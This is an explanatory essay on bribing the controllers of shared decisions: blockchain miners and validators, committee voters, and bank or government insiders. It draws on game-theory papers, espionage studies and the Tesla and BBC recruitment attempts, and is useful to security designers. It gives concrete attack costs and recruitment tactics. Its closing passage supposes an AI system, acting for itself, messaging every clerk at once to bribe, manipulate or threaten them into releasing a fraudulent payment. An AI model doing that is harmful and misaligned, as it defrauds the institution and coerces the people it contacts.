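A blockchain is a shared list of transactions, grouped into *blocks*. Many computers keep copies of it, and when two versions conflict, which is called a *fork*, they need a rule for choosing between them.

In Bitcoin, *miners* run specialised computers that race to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block and receives newly created bitcoins. If the chain splits, the network follows the branch with the most computing work behind it, so miners with more than half of the computing power can replace recent blocks. A thief could use this to sell bitcoins for dollars, then switch the network to a branch in which the sale never happened, and keep both the bitcoins and the dollars.

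Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, uses *validators* to vote on which blocks join the chain. Each validator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as a stake on behaving correctly, and votes with a digital signature. Validators earn small rewards for correct votes, and the system can *slash* (confiscate) the deposit of one who supports two conflicting blocks. Both systems use threshold rules that count computing power or money instead of people.

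Buying enough equipment to outvote Bitcoin's honest miners would be very expensive, and the equipment would lose much of its value if the attack ruined confidence in Bitcoin. In 2016, Joseph Bonneau described a cheaper method, in which the attacker pays existing miners to lend their computing power for a short time and so has no long-term stake in the currency to protect. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) credits him with the first peer-reviewed account of this method.

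A briber can pay thousands of strangers through *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when someone meets a condition. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) describes contracts for renting mining power, including one that doesn't require the briber and the miners to trust each other.

### A bribe that nobody collects

In some cases the briber may not have to pay. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains an attack that Andrew Miller devised against a voting game. In the game, users vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward, P. If people expect each other to vote honestly, honest voting pays best.

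Suppose the statement is false and P is $100. The attacker wants the majority to vote "true", and promises $101 to each person who votes that way, payable only if the majority votes "false". The extra dollar is the epsilon, a mathematical term for a small amount.

| Your vote | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | $100 | $0 |
| "True", without the promise | $0 | $100 |
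| "True", with the promise | $101 | $100 |

The promise makes voting "true" pay better whatever the others do, so selfish voters will all vote "true" and the attacker will owe nothing. The voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the attacker compensates them if it fails.

The attack still requires money, because the voters must believe that the attacker could pay. With 101 voters, the attacker would owe the most, $5,050, if 50 of them voted "true" and narrowly lost. A smart contract can hold that sum where everyone can see it.

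Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin miners face much the same choice. At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning branch and nothing for one on the losing branch. An attacker could promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for each block they mined on the attacking branch if that branch lost. In Buterin's example the attacker cheats many people at once, so no single victim has enough at stake to pay for a defence.

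### Can the voters defend themselves?

One defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down a large deposit. The closer the vote, the more of their deposit voters in the minority lose, and in a near tie they lose all of it. If the deposit is $10,000, the attacker has to promise more than $10,100 to cover the deposit and the lost reward. A successful attack is still free, but the attacker has to show about 100 times as much money as without the deposit.

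Voters might also try to collect from the attacker by agreeing to split their votes. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters vote "false", the honest answer, and 40 vote "true". "False" wins, the 60 receive $100 each, and the attacker has to pay $101 to each of the other 40. But each of the 60 could earn a dollar more by switching sides. If enough of them switch, "true" wins and the attacker pays nothing. Buterin thought a more complicated agreement might work one day but advised designers not to count on it.

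Another possibility is that enough voters are honest whatever the reward. Buterin suggested that altruism might explain why Bitcoin had survived, since an attacker can't be sure of winning if some miners refuse to follow their financial interest. That is somewhat reassuring, but a designer still doesn't know how large a bribe the honest miners would turn down.

### Why a spare vote can lower the price

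The free attack also applies outside blockchains. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee at no cost by promising to pay voters more if they are *pivotal*, meaning that their single vote decides the result.

In an example from the 2004 working paper, three neighbours own a green space together, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply. The sale needs two of their three votes and would cost each neighbour $10,000. The developer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is pivotal.

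If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third can't change the result and gains a dollar by voting yes. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the extra $10,000 covers the loss. Voting yes is therefore better in both cases. When all three vote yes, no single vote decides the result, so the developer pays only $3 to impose $30,000 of losses.

Dal Bó found that this works under any majority rule short of unanimity. If the sale needs all three votes, each neighbour's vote decides the outcome when the other two vote yes, so the developer has to compensate all three in full.

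The price also depends on what the briber can promise. If each payment can depend only on that neighbour's own vote, or only on the final result, the developer has to spend about $20,000, enough to compensate two neighbours in full. Voting yes may also hurt a neighbour personally, such as through guilt or a lost friendship, whether or not the sale goes through. If it takes $3,000 to make up for this, the developer has to pay that amount to all three neighbours, for a total of $9,000.

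Committees can protect themselves by changing the rule after they hear the offers. In Dal Bó's model, free bribery fails if the members can first vote in secret on whether to require unanimity. The protection is strongest when any one member can demand unanimity. A company with a 2-of-3 rule could apply this by letting any controller insist on all three approvals for a suspicious payment.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, found that buying an unnecessary vote can save money even without special payments for pivotal votes. Suppose a proposal needs two votes out of three and would cost each member an amount known only to that member, equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. A briber could guarantee a win by paying two members $100,000 each, or $200,000 in total, since either might have the highest possible loss.

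If the briber makes offers to all three, each member is less likely to be pivotal. Let v be the loss, as a fraction of $100,000, below which members accept. One member's vote is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v therefore expects to lose

v × 2v(1 − v)

by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, or about $29,600. A slightly larger bribe to each member guarantees the result, at a total cost of about $89,000, less than half the cost of bribing two.

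An earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, connects this to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. Judging by a witness's testimony, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believed it would see little point in holding out.

### The price of many small miners

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, applied similar reasoning to Bitcoin. The economist Eric Budish had estimated that bribing the miners would cost at most about

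(T + v)R.

Here R is the reward for one block and T is the number of blocks the attack lasts, so TR is the income miners give up while they take part. The symbol v is the future income, measured in block rewards, that miners would lose if the attack made Bitcoin worthless.

Newman argued that this is far too high when the miners are small. A miner who refuses a bribe saves that future income only if the refusal stops the attack. If f is the largest chance that any one of the bribed miners makes the difference, the price falls to about

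(T + f·v)R.

Suppose the attack lasts up to 2,500 blocks and v is 158,000, the number of blocks Bitcoin adds in just over three years. Budish's formula gives 160,500 block rewards. If f is 1%, Newman's formula gives 4,080, about one fortieth as much. If the miners are sure the attack will succeed without them, f is zero and they need compensation only for the mining income they give up during the attack.

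In a more detailed calculation, Newman assumed that miners with 60% of the computing power would accept bribes and that none of them had more than 5%. Replacing about a day of Bitcoin transactions would then cost an average of about 12,200 bitcoins, or $310 million at 2023 prices. The attacker pays most when the outcome is in doubt, because that is when each miner is most likely to be pivotal. In the worst case, the attack would cost about $60 billion. As in Buterin's attack, the attacker expects to pay much less than it must be able to promise.

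Having many small miners prevents a few of them from controlling the system, but it also gives each one less reason to resist a bribe. A miner one tenth the size contributes one tenth as much to the attack but needs only about one hundredth as much compensation for lost future income, because it has one tenth as much income to lose and is one tenth as likely to decide whether the attack succeeds.

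Miners could restore their bargaining power by agreeing to accept or refuse a bribe together, since a large group is more likely to decide the outcome. Collusion between controllers would then strengthen the control, but Newman doubts that miners could make such a promise believable. Existing groups can also make bribery easier. Many miners join *pools*, which combine their computing power and share the income. An operator who keeps only 1% of a pool's profits has little to lose by selling the whole pool's votes.

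Newman expected the law to deter some attackers, since organising such an attack in the United States would probably count as market manipulation. The law would do less to deter attackers who are anonymous or beyond its reach. Newman had little confidence in altruism, because miners had not left the mining pool F2Pool in large numbers after it manipulated the times on its blocks for profit.

### Programs that buy votes on Ethereum

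Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues wrote and tested three smart contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025). The briber deposits the money and specifies what a validator has to do. The validator submits proof, usually a digital signature, and the contract verifies it and pays, as a human escrow holder would. Setting up a contract cost between $5 and $8 in fees.

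The first contract buys votes to remove a block that another validator has just added. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot one validator proposes a block, and a committee of one thirty-second of the validators votes on it. The attack takes three slots:

1. An honest validator proposes a block. The briber pays committee members to vote for the previous block instead.
2. The briber proposes a rival block that leaves out the honest one, and pays the next committee to vote for it.
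3. The briber proposes a second block on top of the first, and receives the temporary bonus that Ethereum gives to punctual blocks. If the briber's branch now has more support, the remaining validators switch to it.

The attack succeeds if

2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β,

where α is the briber's share of all the stake and β is the share of the remaining stake whose owners accept bribes. The left side is two slots of honest votes. The right side is the punctuality bonus of 0.4 plus one slot of votes from the briber and the bribed validators.

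With α close to zero, the condition becomes 2(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + β, so β must be at least 1.6/3, or about 53%. The briber's own stake counts toward this, so a briber with 20% of all the stake needs to buy the votes of another 33%.

The total bribe is less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, while validators had about $115 billion staked in total. Ethereum has more than a million validators, so each committee has over 30,000 members and the bribe comes to about two cents each. This is enough because a validator gives up at most the reward for a vote. In a short fork, a validator who backed the losing branch can still collect 74% of the full reward. The bribed validators don't sign conflicting votes, so they don't lose their deposits.

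The $334 buys the removal of one recent block, not control of Ethereum. That might be worthwhile if the block contained unusually profitable trades. The briber also has to be the proposer for two slots in a row. Someone with 1% of the stake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this for any given pair of slots, so it happens about once every day and a half. And more than half of the stake has to belong to people whose software checks for bribes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect validators to automate this if bribery becomes normal, but an attacker today would first have to persuade them to install the software.

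The second contract pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the remaining stake. The price is much higher because a validator who leaves gives up years of income. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate it at 9.23 ether per validator, or about $41,000 in September 2025. Their example is Lido, the largest staking organisation, which had 23.9% of the stake. To reach 33%, enough to threaten Ethereum's operation, Lido would have to pay about 318,000 other validators a total of about 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion, to leave. The extra staking income would not cover the cost, so the briber would need another source of profit. Validators could also take the bribe and rejoin under a new address, unless the contract paid them in instalments for staying out.

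The third contract targets the random draw that decides who proposes future blocks. Each validator contributes a number to the draw, and those who go last can change the result by withholding theirs. A validator with the last two turns can choose among four results, and the contract auctions that choice. Randomly selecting which two bank clerks are on duty, as discussed earlier, stops a criminal from choosing the pair only if the criminal can't bribe whoever runs the draw.

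### How much do deposits help?

Karakostas and colleagues compared bribes paid to everyone who takes part with bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. In Buterin's attack, the bribe is paid only if the attack fails. Without slashing, the three kinds of bribe have different effects on a validator too small to decide the outcome.

| When the bribe pays | If the validator expects failure | If the validator expects success |
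|---|---|---|
| Whatever happens | Takes the bribe and expects no harm | Takes the bribe, since refusing would not prevent the harm |
| Only if the attack succeeds | Has nothing to gain by joining | Joins for the bribe |
| Only if the attack fails | Joins for the bribe | Joins to be on the winning side |

A bribe paid only if the attack succeeds leaves two stable outcomes, one where everybody is honest and one where everybody joins. A bribe paid whether or not the attack succeeds is more dangerous because honesty is no longer stable. Each validator can take the money, believing that the others will stop the attack.

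Slashing can make honesty stable again. If a validator would lose a $100,000 deposit for taking part, a $20,000 bribe is not enough as long as the attack is likely to fail. But if a successful attack would cut the currency's price by 90%, a validator who expects it to succeed also expects the deposit to be worth only $10,000 afterward, and does better by taking the bribe. If the attack would make the currency worthless, almost any bribe is enough, so the most destructive attacks can be the cheapest to sustain once validators expect them to succeed.

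Karakostas and colleagues also calculated how large a briber's budget deposits can deter. In the systems they examined, a block needs signatures from two thirds of the committee's stake. For two conflicting blocks to pass, validators with at least one third of the stake must sign both, and they can lose their deposits for doing so. In January 2024, one third of the deposits was worth $21.5 billion on Ethereum and $30 million on Polkadot, a smaller system. If a briber has less than this, there is a stable outcome in which the attack fails, but there may also be one in which it succeeds, so these figures are not guaranteed minimum prices.

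The $21.5 billion is the price of bribing Ethereum's validators to sign two conflicting blocks, which leaves proof that anyone can verify and can lose a validator its whole deposit. The $334 is the price of bribing them to vote once for the briber's branch, which breaks no rule the system can punish. Newman likewise concluded that slashing brings the price of an attack on Ethereum back to near Budish's estimate, but only for attacks that put the participants' deposits at risk. Slashing also does nothing against validators who quietly leave out somebody's transactions, because nobody can prove they did it on purpose.

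Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, propose protocols that make colluders easier to expose by letting one participant publish a cryptographic proof of what the others did. This resembles offering leniency to the first bank clerk who confesses, except that honest participants don't have to fear a false accusation.

### Has anyone tried it?

None of these papers reports a confirmed case of someone bribing enough miners or validators to rewrite a major blockchain. Attackers have gained majorities on several cryptocurrencies, according to Newman, but they may not have bribed anyone. Karakostas and colleagues note that bribery is hard to identify, especially when payment happens outside the blockchain. The lack of known cases might mean that miners are more honest than those in the models, that bribery isn't profitable enough, or that attackers have kept their bribes secret.

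*Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) suggests that the design of the voting system makes a large difference to what bribes achieve. It tested attacks in which validators profit by manipulating how transactions enter the record. On the Bullshark protocol, bribing three honest validators to leave out a victim's block raised a lone attacker's success rate to 66%. Four attackers working together succeeded only 58% of the time, partly because the attack also damaged their own blocks. On the Mysticeti protocol, the same bribes made no difference, since a lone attacker already succeeded 76% of the time.

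*STAKE* (2026) describes a system in which large enough deposits protect against double-spending even if the attackers give all their gains to the validators they bribe. These deposits have to be larger than those needed without bribery.

A system can also rely on participants to raise an alarm. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) considers a briber who secretly pays participants to stay silent about an attack that a single alert would stop. The briber has to silence everyone, and the bribes required grow with the number of participants. Adding people therefore strengthens this kind of alarm, although it can weaken a rule that lets any two people approve an act.

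### What changes when there are only two controllers?

Suppose two managers must both approve opening a vault. A successful theft would ruin the company and cost each manager $300,000 in lost income. Approving the theft would also cost a manager $200,000 in expected punishment, even if the theft failed.

Buterin's free attack doesn't work here. Once one manager has agreed, the other's approval would make the theft succeed, so a promise to pay only if the theft fails is worth nothing to the second manager. Refusing saves that manager $500,000. The managers also lack the reward for siding with a majority that made voters in Buterin's game afraid to hold out. To be sure that both managers will approve, the attacker has to offer each of them more than $500,000.

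Dal Bó's model gives the price of guaranteed success under different rules, assuming the attacker knows each manager's losses and can promise to pay extra for pivotal votes.

| Rule | Only the shared loss of $300,000 each | With a personal cost of $200,000 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2-of-3 | Almost nothing | $600,000 |
| 3-of-3 | $900,000 | $1,500,000 |

Adding a third manager without raising the number of approvals required makes bribery cheaper. The attacker can recruit all three so that no single manager's approval is necessary, and then has to compensate them only for their personal costs. This effect is separate from the problem described earlier, that a larger pool gives the attacker more candidates.

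The risk of personal loss also keeps the 2-of-3 price above zero, and that loss is usually much larger for people than for validators. A validator in the $334 attack risks about two cents, while a vault manager risks prison and may refuse a bribe of any size.

Hearing that everyone else has agreed also reassures a small miner, whose refusal would then change nothing, but a manager under a 2-of-2 rule learns from it that refusing would stop the theft.

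An attacker might therefore do better by letting each manager believe that the other will refuse. Suppose each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will approve. The expected cost of approving is then

$200,000 + 0.05 × $300,000 = $215,000.

If the attacker offers each of them slightly more than this, whatever the outcome, both may approve, and the theft then succeeds for about $430,000. Karakostas and colleagues found the same danger in bribes of this kind. The danger is smaller when the second person can see what the first has done. A clerk who releases payments knows that a colleague has already entered this one, so the clerk can't hope that the colleague will stop it.

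Companies can copy slashing by holding back part of a controller's pay and cancelling it after misconduct. If they hold it in company shares, a theft that ruins the company makes the shares worthless for everyone. Under a 2-of-2 rule, either controller can still protect the shares by refusing to join the theft. In a large group, one refusal may not be enough to stop it, so cash held by an outside trustee would be a better deposit.

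Automatic payment is harder to copy outside a blockchain. A smart contract can verify a signature, but not whether a guard left a door unlocked or an officer turned a key. It would need a witness or a camera that both the briber and the person being bribed trust.

Digital treasuries are the main exception, because signers approve a transfer from a multi-signature wallet by signing it. The transaction that steals the funds could also pay the signers their shares, so they would not have to trust the thief to pay later. The thieves at Bybit and Drift deceived the signers rather than bribing them. A company with a 2-of-5 wallet still has some protection that Ethereum lacks, since it knows its five signers by name and can take them to court.

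## What limits an adversary who must recruit several vetted insiders?

In the models of vote buying, a refusal has no consequences for the briber. In a bank or a missile force, anyone who hears the offer can report it. The person can therefore accept, refuse and keep quiet, or report the offer. The chance of a report is the *pitch risk*. One report can end the whole attempt, because the organisation can freeze payments, warn other staff and call the police.

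### Two acceptances before one report

Suppose each person an adversary approaches decides independently, with a 10% chance of accepting, a 60% chance of refusing and saying nothing, and a 30% chance of reporting the approach. These rates are invented.

If the act needs two particular people, both must accept, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the adversary approaches both, the chance that at least one reports is

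1 − 0.7² = 51%.

In the other 48% of attempts, the adversary fails but nobody raises the alarm.

If any two people from a large staff will do, the adversary can carry on after a silent refusal, so only acceptances and reports matter. An acceptance comes before a report with probability 0.1/0.4, or one in four. The chance of two acceptances before the first report is

(0.1/0.4)² ≈ 6%.

The earlier table on 2-of-n rules left out the possibility that insiders report an adversary's approach. Including these reports greatly reduces the estimated danger of a large pool, as long as the adversary approaches people one at a time.

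| People who could approve | Chance that at least two would accept | Chance of two acceptances before the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 8% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 6% |
| 20 | 61% | 6% |

Having more than about ten people to approach barely helps the adversary, because someone will probably have reported an approach by then. If the adversary needs three recruits from a large staff instead of two, the chance of success falls by three quarters, to about 1.6%.

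### How much depends on the reporting rate?

The next table keeps the acceptance rate at 10% and changes only the share of people who report.

| Chance that each person reports | At least one of two named people reports | Two acceptances before the first report, large staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 3% |
| 30% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 83% |

If the adversary must recruit two named people, the chance of success is 1% in every row, because a silent refusal blocks the act just as a report does. With a large staff, the adversary can ask someone else, so silent refusals give no protection unless the adversary runs out of people to ask.

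The result depends on the ratio of acceptances to reports. If vetting cut the acceptance rate to 1% but only 3% of people reported, the adversary's chance of recruiting two people from a very large staff would still be 6%. If nobody reported, the adversary would need about 200 approaches on average to find two willing people. A small bank might be safe only because it has too few employees, since with 50 suitable staff the chance that at least two would accept is about 9%.

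A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. If managers dismiss half of all reports as misunderstandings, a 30% reporting rate protects the bank only as well as a 15% rate would, and the adversary's chance of success rises from 6% to 16%.

Reporting rates probably also differ between workplaces. Suppose half of all banks have a rate of 50% and the other half a rate of 10%. The average is still 30%, but the adversary's average chance of success is 14% instead of 6%, because the low rate raises that chance more than the high rate lowers it. An adversary who can identify and target the banks with the 10% rate succeeds 25% of the time.

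### When does it help to approach everyone at once?

Under a 2-of-2 rule, an adversary who approaches both people on the same day, before either can report, has the same chance of success as one who approaches them one at a time. The adversary succeeds only if both people accept, and in that case neither has reported.

Under a 2-of-10 rule, an adversary who approaches all ten people at once has a 26% chance that at least two accept and a 97% chance that at least one reports the approach. If the adversary can finish the act before anyone responds to a report, the chance of success is 26%. Otherwise the adversary needs at least two acceptances and no reports, which happens only about 1% of the time, compared with a 6% chance of success from approaching people one by one.

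Approaching several insiders at once therefore helps an adversary only if the recruits can act before the organisation responds. The Drift thieves emptied the exchange in about 12 minutes, and few security offices could receive a report, believe it and stop a transfer in that time. A compulsory delay would give a report time to arrive.

### Studying a person before asking

A failed pitch can expose the recruiter and everyone already recruited, so intelligence services have good reason to study people before approaching them. Suppose this study identifies two people who would each accept with probability 40% and report the pitch with probability 10%. The chance that both accept rises from 1% to 16%, and the chance of at least one report falls from 51% to 19%.

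Some indirect evidence suggests that adversaries do better when they select insiders carefully. *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's summary of American espionage cases up to 1998, reports that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers before they could pass any information, compared with 7% of recruits. But volunteers often contact embassies that the FBI watches, so they would probably fail more often even if careful selection made no difference. The figures also leave out everyone who turned a recruiter down.

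Studying a potential recruit takes time. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes how the FBI tested Robert Hoffman, who retired from the US Navy in 2011 after 20 years of work with highly classified information. An undercover agent spent five months getting to know him. The FBI then sent him a letter that seemed to come from Russia, and he agreed to help within hours. He later received a 30-year sentence. Hoffman was a single, carefully chosen target, so his case is weak evidence of how most people would respond. He was also retired, so he could only supply secrets from memory and couldn't turn a key or approve a payment.

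The adversary needs two suitable people who hold matching duties at the same time. If 5% of a bank's clerks are suitable, both clerks are suitable in only one pair in 400. If ten clerks take turns entering payments and another ten take turns releasing them, the chance that each group contains at least one suitable person is about 16%. Even if each group has one suitable person, those two will work together on only one day in 100 when the bank picks each day's clerks at random.

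The first recruit also has to stay willing while the adversary looks for the second. If each recruit has a 5% chance every month of changing jobs or having second thoughts, the chance that both are still available after a year is 29%.

An intelligence service can sometimes wait for a recruit to reach the right job. According to Herbig, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers began spying for Cuba in 1978. A Cuban intelligence official told Kendall to look for work in Washington with access to secrets, and in 1985 he became an analyst at the State Department. Gwendolyn never had access of her own. To defeat a two-person rule, Cuba would have had to place a second person in a matching job while Kendall still held his.

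Recruiters can save some of this effort by letting people come to them. In 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that Chinese military intelligence was advertising false jobs online. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, the recruiters rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. They first assign ordinary-looking research, then ask for more privileged material. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

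This gradual method suits collecting information, because each report has some value and one person can write it alone. Opening a vault is harder to divide into harmless-looking steps, though the Drift thieves did something similar by deceiving the signers. Studying two specific controllers also takes far more work than sorting job applications, unless software can do most of it.

### Recruits and accomplices among American spies

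The largest public record of recruited insiders is Herbig's study for the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, and records how 207 of them started.

| How they became spies | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They volunteered | 120 | 58% |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited them | 57 | 28% |
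| Family or friends recruited them | 30 | 14% |

A foreign intelligence service avoids most of the risk of making a recruitment pitch when an insider volunteers, because the insider makes the first approach. But a service that needs two people with matching duties can hardly count on both to volunteer.

The share of recruited spies who were brought in by family or friends rose from 21% among those who began spying before 1980 to a little over 40% among those who began later. This fits the earlier argument that people who know each other well can raise the subject of a crime at less risk.

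The best figures on accomplices are in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study of 150 spies. It found that 64 of them, or 43%, worked with at least one other person.

| How they worked | People | Caught before passing information | Spied for at least five years, among those who passed information |
|---|---|---|---|
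| Alone | 86 | 31% | 27% |
| In a pair | 39 | 18% | 22% |
| In a group of three or more | 25 | 20% | 45% |

Family or friends had recruited about 20 of the 32 recruits who worked in pairs or groups, compared with 2 of the 22 who worked alone. Foreign services recruited the rest. Neither study counts how often a service separately recruited two people whose duties matched, the case that matters most for a two-person control.

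Many of the accomplices could not have supplied a second approval, because only one person in the pair was an insider. In Herbig's later study, 62 people had no security clearance when they started, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets.

Spies with accomplices failed less often at the first attempt, even though every extra person could have reported them. One reason may be that they mostly chose relatives and friends, who were unlikely to do so. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest that a partner's support also helped. The long careers of groups may also reflect the fact that a spy who survives for years has more time to find accomplices, as John Walker did.

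### What the known cases leave out

Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more American spies whom the authorities have not found or publicly named. If some kinds of spy are easier to catch than others, the shares in the tables are wrong.

Suppose investigators catch 80% of volunteers but only 40% of the people whom foreign services recruit. There would then be 150 volunteers in total, of whom 120 are known, and about 143 recruits, of whom 57 are known. The two groups would be almost equal in size, although the data include about twice as many volunteers.

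The share of caught spies who had accomplices could be higher than the share among all spies. If each spy has a 30% chance of giving themselves away, and investigators who find one member of a pair always find the other, they will catch 51% of the spies who work in pairs but only 30% of those who work alone. The share could also be too low, because a caught spy who never names a partner will appear in the data as a lone spy.

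The pitch-risk calculation has a more serious problem, because the studies include only people who spied or tried to. Foreign services recruited 57 of them, but might have approached 100 people or 10,000. People who refused don't appear, whether or not they reported the approach, so the data can't provide the acceptance rate or the reporting rate.

### An offer to a Tesla employee

Unusual detail is public about two failed attempts to recruit insiders because the people approached refused and came forward. In each case the criminals needed only one insider.

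The first was at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), a criminal complaint with an FBI agent's affidavit, does not name the company, but Fortune (2020) reported that Elon Musk confirmed it was Tesla.

Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, had met the employee in 2016. He messaged the employee on 16 July 2020, then flew to the United States and spent several days with the employee and some friends. On 3 August he offered the employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. His group planned to steal data and demand a ransom for keeping it private.

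The employee told the company's security office, which contacted the FBI, and kept meeting Kriuchkov while working with investigators. According to the affidavit, the employee did this out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and had not asked for payment. The Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) reports that Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following March. The U.S. Department of Justice said the response by the company and the FBI had stopped the extortion "at its inception".

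Kriuchkov could not tell that the employee who appeared to accept his offer had reported him. If he had needed a second employee, he might have led the FBI to that person.

The case also shows that recruitment can move slowly after the pitch. Kriuchkov first said part of the money could come in advance, then said his group never paid in advance, and finally told the employee to do nothing until a bitcoin payment arrived. That last conversation came 18 days after the pitch, although the employee's cooperation with the FBI may have prolonged the talks. A report at any point in those 18 days would have come in time.

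Money was also a constraint. According to Fortune, the group hoped to extort $4 million, and Kriuchkov told the employee that his own share had shrunk to pay for the $1 million offer. Recruiting a second insider on the same terms would have raised the cost to $2 million, half the ransom the group hoped for.

### An offer to a BBC reporter

In July 2025 a stranger offered Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter who covers cybercrime, 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. The stranger claimed to represent Medusa, a criminal group that breaks into organisations' computers and demands ransoms. Tidy writes in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the stranger raised the offer to 25% and said this would be worth millions. When Tidy asked how he could be sure of payment, the stranger offered a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

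The group apparently assumed, wrongly, that Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems, and it may not have realised that he was a journalist. Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along to learn how such deals work. After three days he decided to talk to the BBC's security team, but because it was a Sunday, he planned to wait until the next morning.

Before Tidy had agreed to anything, his phone filled with requests to approve logins to his BBC account. Approving one by mistake would have let the criminals in. He called the security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution. The criminals apologised and repeated the offer, then disappeared when he stopped replying.

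Tidy's account shows that even someone who knows exactly what is happening may take days to tell the people who can respond, though he was gathering material for a story and an ordinary employee might have reported sooner. When he stalled, the criminals moved from bribery to deception, so refusing an offer does not make a controller safe.

Tidy's report protected his own account. It would have helped against the same offer to a second BBC employee only if it led the security team to warn others or look for similar approaches. Reporting also inconvenienced Tidy slightly, because he temporarily lost access to his email and other work systems. Staff who expect to lose access may hesitate to report an offer they have already turned down.

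These two cases don't show how often people report being approached. The public rarely learns about a pitch that the target refused but didn't report, and someone who accepts has good reason to hide it. Medusa's representative told Tidy that insiders had helped the group attack two other organisations, but criminals have a reason to exaggerate their success.

### How often do people report an approach?

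Governments have published large counts of approaches by foreign spies, but these don't show what share of approaches people report. When the UK government launched an app to help staff spot false profiles, it quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that MI5 had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) cites a later MI5 figure of more than 20,000 people. MI5 may have learned of some approaches from the people approached and of others by tracing the false accounts.

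More recent warnings describe growing activity. In November 2025 MI5 told British lawmakers that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn to contact people "at scale", according to Hui (2025), *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) says the Chinese services in the Five Eyes alert were targeting current and former government and military staff. For security reasons, *Covert Connections*, an article in a US Air Force journal, does not give the number of suspicious LinkedIn offers under investigation. That number would also exclude approaches that nobody reported.

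*Think before you link*, guidance from Britain's NPSA, tells staff to report suspicious profiles to their security manager, but staff first have to recognise them. In the Portsmouth survey of 2,000 professionals, 77% had received connection requests from strangers, and more than half were not confident they could spot a false profile. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) says that people often realise what is happening only after they have shared something they shouldn't have. Reporting the approach at that point also means admitting a mistake.

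People may also stay silent about a colleague. Herbig and Wiskoff found that reports from co-workers helped catch some American spies, but that reluctance to report let others continue spying.

Smugglers at the port of Rotterdam need help from port workers to get drugs past customs. In a small survey of more than 200 truck drivers and terminal workers there, about one in seven port workers and one in ten drivers said criminals had approached them, according to NL Times' *Organized crime increasingly target Rotterdam port workers* (2017).

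An employer could use such a survey to estimate a rough reporting rate. If one in seven of 1,000 workers has been approached, and ten of those 143 or so people have told the security office, the reporting rate is about 7%. At that rate, and with the acceptance rate still at 10%, an adversary who needs two people from a large staff would succeed about 35% of the time. An anonymous survey would have to cover the same period as the security office's records, and some of those who accepted would still lie.

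Fear could keep the rate of reporting low. In BBC's *The 'cocaine collectors' retrieving smuggled drugs in Rotterdam*, a man who retrieves drugs from the port says his associates threaten the children of customs officers who refuse to help. The pitch-risk calculation assumes that a refusal ends the matter, but an officer whose children are threatened may soon give in and be too afraid to report the approach.

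Smugglers seem to find it hard to rely on many insiders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that getting illegal shipments through ports by bribery requires many accomplices, according to Maritime Professional. Criminal groups are therefore looking for methods that need far fewer. Requiring more approvals may deter an adversary from recruiting the approvers, but it may also lead that adversary to look for a route that needs no approval.

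## Could an AI system approach every controller at once?

A human recruiter may need months to study two controllers and win their trust, and a single report can ruin the attempt. AI could make this work much cheaper and faster. Suppose an adversary wants a bank to release a fraudulent payment and privately messages every clerk who could help, all on the same morning. The adversary offers money to a clerk with debts, listens sympathetically to one who resents the bank, and threatens another. The adversary might be a criminal using AI, or an AI system acting for itself.

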